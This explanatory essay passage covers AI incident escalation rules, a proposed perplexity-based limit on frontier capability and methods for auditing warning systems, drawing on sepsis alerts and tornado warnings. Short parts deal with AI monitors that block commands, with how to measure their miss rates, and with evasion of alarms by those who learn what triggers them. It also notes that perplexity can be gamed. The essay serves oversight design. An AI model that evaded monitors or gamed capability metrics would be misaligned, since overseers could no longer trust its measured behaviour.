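Governments have begun to require companies to report serious incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 with its own set of eight criteria, which it tries out on ten incidents. It finds several kinds of harm that the legal triggers can miss.

An incident can be dangerous before it causes harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to recover the weights. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation for such cases, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

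Harm can also accumulate across many incidents. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A rule applied to each image separately might never reach its threshold for a severe incident, so Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents with the same cause together.

Some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If any harm were enough to trigger action, the trigger would always be active, but it would never activate if it required a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally.

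Unlike catastrophes, these cases are common enough to measure well. With 500,000 independent cases a week, chance alone would seldom change the total by more than about 0.3%, so a rise of 1%, or 5,000 people, would be easy to detect. Investigators would still need to check whether the number of users or the definition of a case had changed. If regulators based the tolerance on the current rate, they would be treating 500,000 cases a week as normal, so they would need to judge separately whether that level is acceptable.

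Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents in their trial to represent serious risks and included no sample of ordinary events. The trial can therefore show what their criteria miss, but not how many false alarms the criteria would raise.

### Agreeing on a response, and on a shared limit

Even a good trigger achieves little if nobody has agreed what to do next. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that each company's triggers are internal, and that governments, cloud providers and other companies don't know how that company would respond in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry where AI companies, governments and cloud providers would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act, which would make the plans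 more like the binding triggers used in disaster aid.

Companies have reasons to resist published triggers. A company that slows down bears most of the losses, while the benefits are spread across society, and a published trigger leaves it less free to change its mind. Anthropic also cited this problem when it gave up its commitment to pause.

A limit that applied to every company would reduce this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model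 gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N* to the *N* tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. Any company can calculate perplexity during training, and because it is a single number on a continuous scale, it is easier to set a margin below a limit. Companies would need to use the same hidden texts and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

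Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he gives Anthropic's figures on this measure and offers to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such practice can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

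These objections apply more strongly to using perplexity as the only limit than to using it as an alarm. If a model's perplexity is unusually low, the company could be required to test the model thoroughly and show its safeguards to outsiders. A higher perplexity shouldn't exempt a model from testing, because the model may have gained dangerous abilities in other ways.

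## Reviewing a warning system once it is in use

Operators of a warning system need to keep checking that its alarms are as reliable as past data suggested. Records collected during use can be misleading because people usually investigate alarms but ignore periods without them, and because acting on an alarm can prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

### What to record

For every case, the log should include the score, the threshold at the time, whether the system raised an alarm, how people responded, and what happened. Scores from cases without an alarm are needed to work out how many alarms a different threshold would have raised. American tornado forecasters lack this information. Glahn (2005) points out that nobody knows how many times forecasters have correctly decided not to issue a warning. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather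 Service Tornado Warnings*, therefore had to assume that tornadoes occur in a tenth of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning.

The log should also have separate entries for whether a warning came and how early it came. The US National Weather Service used to count tornadoes without an advance warning as having zero lead time. Its average lead time rose after 1986, but Brooks and Correia found that the whole increase came from warning of more tornadoes. The notice given by advance warnings stayed at about 19 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

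A flood that arrives without a warning is obvious, but a failed AI run may go unnoticed unless somebody reads it. If reviewers read only the runs with an alarm, they will record no misses, and the hit rate will appear to be 100%. They therefore also need to read a random sample of the runs without an alarm.

Reviewers can calculate how many silent cases (those with no warning) to check using the same method that gives the number of clean runs needed to check an AI monitor's false-alarm rate. If 1% of the silent cases are misses, checking 100 of them gives a 63% chance of finding at least one miss, and checking 299 gives a 95% chance. Estimating a miss rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point requires a larger sample of about 1,500 cases.

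Suppose the alarm sounds for the top 500 invented cases, and reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,500 silent ones and find 12 events. They would estimate 114 misses in total, close to the true figure of 110. With 90 hits, that gives a hit rate of 44%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 58%.

With the threshold at the top 500, reviewers would find no more misses just below it than further down, because the ranking is uninformative below that point. If the threshold were at the top 100, checking more of the next 400 would make sense, since 10% of them are events. The reviewers would then have to weight each band by its size when estimating the total number of misses.

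The definition of the event shouldn't depend on the alarm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four American health systems. Patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can therefore look correct because it prompted these orders, and untreated sepsis never counts as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version's launch.

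### Prevented events that look like false alarms

Suppose people act on every alarm for the top 500 invented cases and prevent half of the events that would have followed. The 500 alarms are then followed by 45 events instead of 90, so precision appears to fall from 18% to 9%. The apparent hit rate falls from 45% to 29%, and the apparent AUROC from 0.71 to 0.62. The predictor is as good as before, but someone who trusted these figures might raise the threshold or abandon the system.

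Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem for hospital alerts. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent hit rate was about 40% too low and the apparent precision about 65% too low. The event rate among patients without an alert stayed accurate, as long as the model influenced doctors only through its alerts. Reviewers can therefore still get a reliable estimate of that rate from a random sample of cases without alerts.

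Ansari and colleagues correct the record by estimating how many events the alerts prevented:

true precision = observed precision + (events prevented / number of alarms)

In the example, adding back the 45 prevented events gives the original precision of 18%. But this requires knowing how well the action works. If reviewers wrongly believed that it prevented 30% of events, they would estimate a precision of 13%, and if they believed that it prevented 70%, they would estimate 30%. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can give a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect.

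A fall in AUROC can even be a sign that a warning system is helping. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple case with two groups of previously untreated patients, where doctors start using a model to treat only the group at higher risk. If the AUROC then falls, the treatment has helped that group, and if it rises, the treatment has harmed it. They also show that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its launch, using it has not changed the outcomes.

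There are several ways to get a more reliable record:

- **Silent running.** Before launch, the system scores cases for a while without showing anyone the alarms. This gives a clean baseline, though it can't reveal later changes.
- **Random withholding.** After launch, the operator ignores a random share of alarms and compares the outcomes.
- **A staggered start.** Sites begin using the system at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as a comparison.
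- **Comparison with places that didn't act.** This needs no experiment, but the places may differ in other ways.

Randomly withholding action after some alarms is the most direct test of its effect, but it can leave people unprotected. Ansari and colleagues note that this objection grows stronger once an alert becomes part of standard care. It is weakest where the benefit of acting is in doubt, usually just above the threshold. Even there, a trial can take a long time. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the event rate from 10% to 5% requires about 430 alarms with action and 430 without.

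With AI systems, operators can often check whether a warning was right even after acting on it. If a monitor blocks a command, the command remains in the log, and a reviewer can judge whether it was dangerous. If a monitor stops runs because it predicts they will fail, the operator can let a random few continue in a copy of the environment where they can do no damage, to see whether they fail.

Near misses also provide evidence. If a river rises almost to the danger level after an alarm, the alarm was better founded than one followed by a dry week. *False alarms and close calls* (2007) argues that the usual measures of tornado warnings miscount false alarms. Operators should define a near miss in advance, or they may excuse every false alarm as one. They should also count near misses in the sample of silent cases, to see whether near misses are more common after an alarm.

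### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

False alarms may make people less likely to act on later warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. American tornado warnings are a good place to look for it because about three quarters of them have been false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning.

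Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, people had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. But people's own estimates of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they acted, and the actual ratio did not predict those estimates once the analysis allowed for other factors. Almost 65% of respondents thought that false alarms were very rare or never happened, although most of the counties had ratios above 50%.

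A ratio that people don't notice seems unlikely to change their behaviour, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. The evidence is also limited, despite the 804 interviews, because the ratio could take at most 17 values, one for each event. Only 11% of the households the interviewers tried to reach took part.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that the real false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Both teams found that people underestimate how often warnings are wrong. They disagree about whether the real ratio affects behaviour, and surveys of this kind cannot rule out that other differences between places explain the results.

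An experiment can. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer gave advice, using a different threshold for each group:

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Average expected cost per night |
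|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students' trust rose as false alarms became less common, but raising the threshold above 20% hardly improved their decisions. At 40%, the computer failed to advise salting before 11 of the 18 frosts. Showing students the chance of frost along with the advice saved about $50 a night on average, more than any change of threshold did. However, the study tested only a narrow range of false-alarm ratios, and students losing imaginary money may respond differently from families sheltering from a tornado.

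If false alarms do reduce compliance, the best threshold may differ from the one the cost-loss rule gives, as Roulston and Smith (2004) point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, acting on the top 500 invented cases saves 65 units compared with never acting, while acting on the top 100 saves 45. If people obey every alarm at the higher threshold, which covers the top 100, lowering it to cover the top 500 is worthwhile only if they still obey at least 69% of alarms (45/65). An operator can measure compliance by logging what people do after each alarm.

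Hospital staff may see false alarms many times a day. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Those figures imply a precision of about 12%.

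The second version did better in the 227,091 hospital visits that Wong and colleagues examined. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and at a hit rate of 60%, its precision was 13% to 26%. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

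These studies measure how many false alarms staff face but don't measure whether staff stop responding. The trial of Claude Code's approval requests gives more direct evidence of fatigue, because testers rejected a dangerous command less often late in a session.

### When a fixed threshold changes meaning

The same score can mean different things in different places. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. Similar differences can develop over time, which statisticians call drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists changes in patients, treatments and measurement methods among the causes. Replacing one AI model with another can also change the base rate suddenly, and people who want to avoid an alarm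 can learn what sets it off.

The table shows how several changes would affect the invented data if the threshold stayed at the score that originally selected the top 500 cases.

| What changes | Alarms per 10,000 cases | Event rate after an alarm | Event rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 18% | 1.2% |
| Action prevents half of the events after alarms | 500 | 9% | 1.2% |
| Scores rise for no good reason, doubling the alarms | 1,000 | 10% | 1.2% |
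| Events become twice as common | 582 | 31% | 2.3% |
| Half of the events that would have set off an alarm now get low scores | 455 | 10% | 1.6% |

Precision falls by about half in three of these situations, including the one where the system is working well. Reviewers can detect the rise in scores from the number of alarms, and the sample of cases that raised no alarm helps them distinguish prevention from evasion.

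Alarm counts are available immediately. If cases are independent, chance alone would seldom move the count outside 435 to 565, so a count outside that range should prompt an investigation. This check would catch the doubling of events and the rise in scores, but not the evasion. Reliably telling a silent event rate of 1.6% from one of 1.2% would require about 10,000 checked cases in each period. An easier test for evasion is to feed the system realistic examples of known failures and see how many it catches.

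When outcomes take a long time to arrive, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. If the model gets worse at predicting the earlier outcome, that is a reason to investigate.

The hit rate can also fall because forecasters have raised their threshold for warning rather than lost skill. In 2011, forecasters warned in advance of about 70% of American tornadoes. From 2013 to 2016, they warned of about 50%, and the average notice had fallen from 19 minutes to less than 16, but the false-alarm ratio had fallen too. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before warning, after calls for fewer false alarms following the deadly tornadoes of 2011. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which faced no such pressure, showed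 little or no change.

To separate skill from the threshold, they assume that the evidence for a tornado follows bell curves of equal width in cases with and without one. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *z* the inverse of Φ. If the hit rate falls from 70% to 50% while the false-alarm rate falls from 23% to 10%, *d′* stays near 1.3, so only the threshold has changed. If the false-alarm rate falls only to 18%, *d′* drops to 0.9, and skill has declined. This measure doesn't suit a predictor with skill only at high scores, for which a comparison of likelihood ratios by band is better.

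### When to move the threshold

A single miss is a poor reason to lower a threshold. If the invented predictor raises an alarm for the top 500 of 10,000 cases, it misses 110 events even when it works as expected. Those events are spread almost evenly over the 9,500 cases without an alarm, so lowering the threshold far enough to catch a typical one would add about 4,750 alarms. Raising the threshold after every false alarm would be just as arbitrary.

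It is better to decide in advance when to review the system, perhaps after a fixed number of alarms, and what evidence would justify a change. At each review, the operator can recalculate the event rate in each band, add back an estimate of prevented events, and compare the result with the cost-loss ratio. If the confidence interval includes that ratio, the data don't yet show that the threshold should move.

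A change in the base rate can also justify a new threshold. In the invented example, only the top 100 cases qualify for action at a cost-loss ratio of 15%. If events became twice as common, the event rate at the scores of the next 400 cases would rise from 10% to about 18%, so the operator should lower the threshold to include them. A change in the cost of acting or in the loss it averts is also a good reason to move the threshold.

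Before changing the threshold, the operator can use the logged scores to work out how many alarms the new one would have raised. The log should record the date of the change and the reason for it, and later reviews should keep the periods before and after the change separate.

A serious miss still deserves an immediate investigation, which may reveal that a sensor had failed, that the system never scored the case, or that someone saw the alarm and did nothing. In those cases the fault itself needs fixing, since a lower threshold wouldn't have helped.
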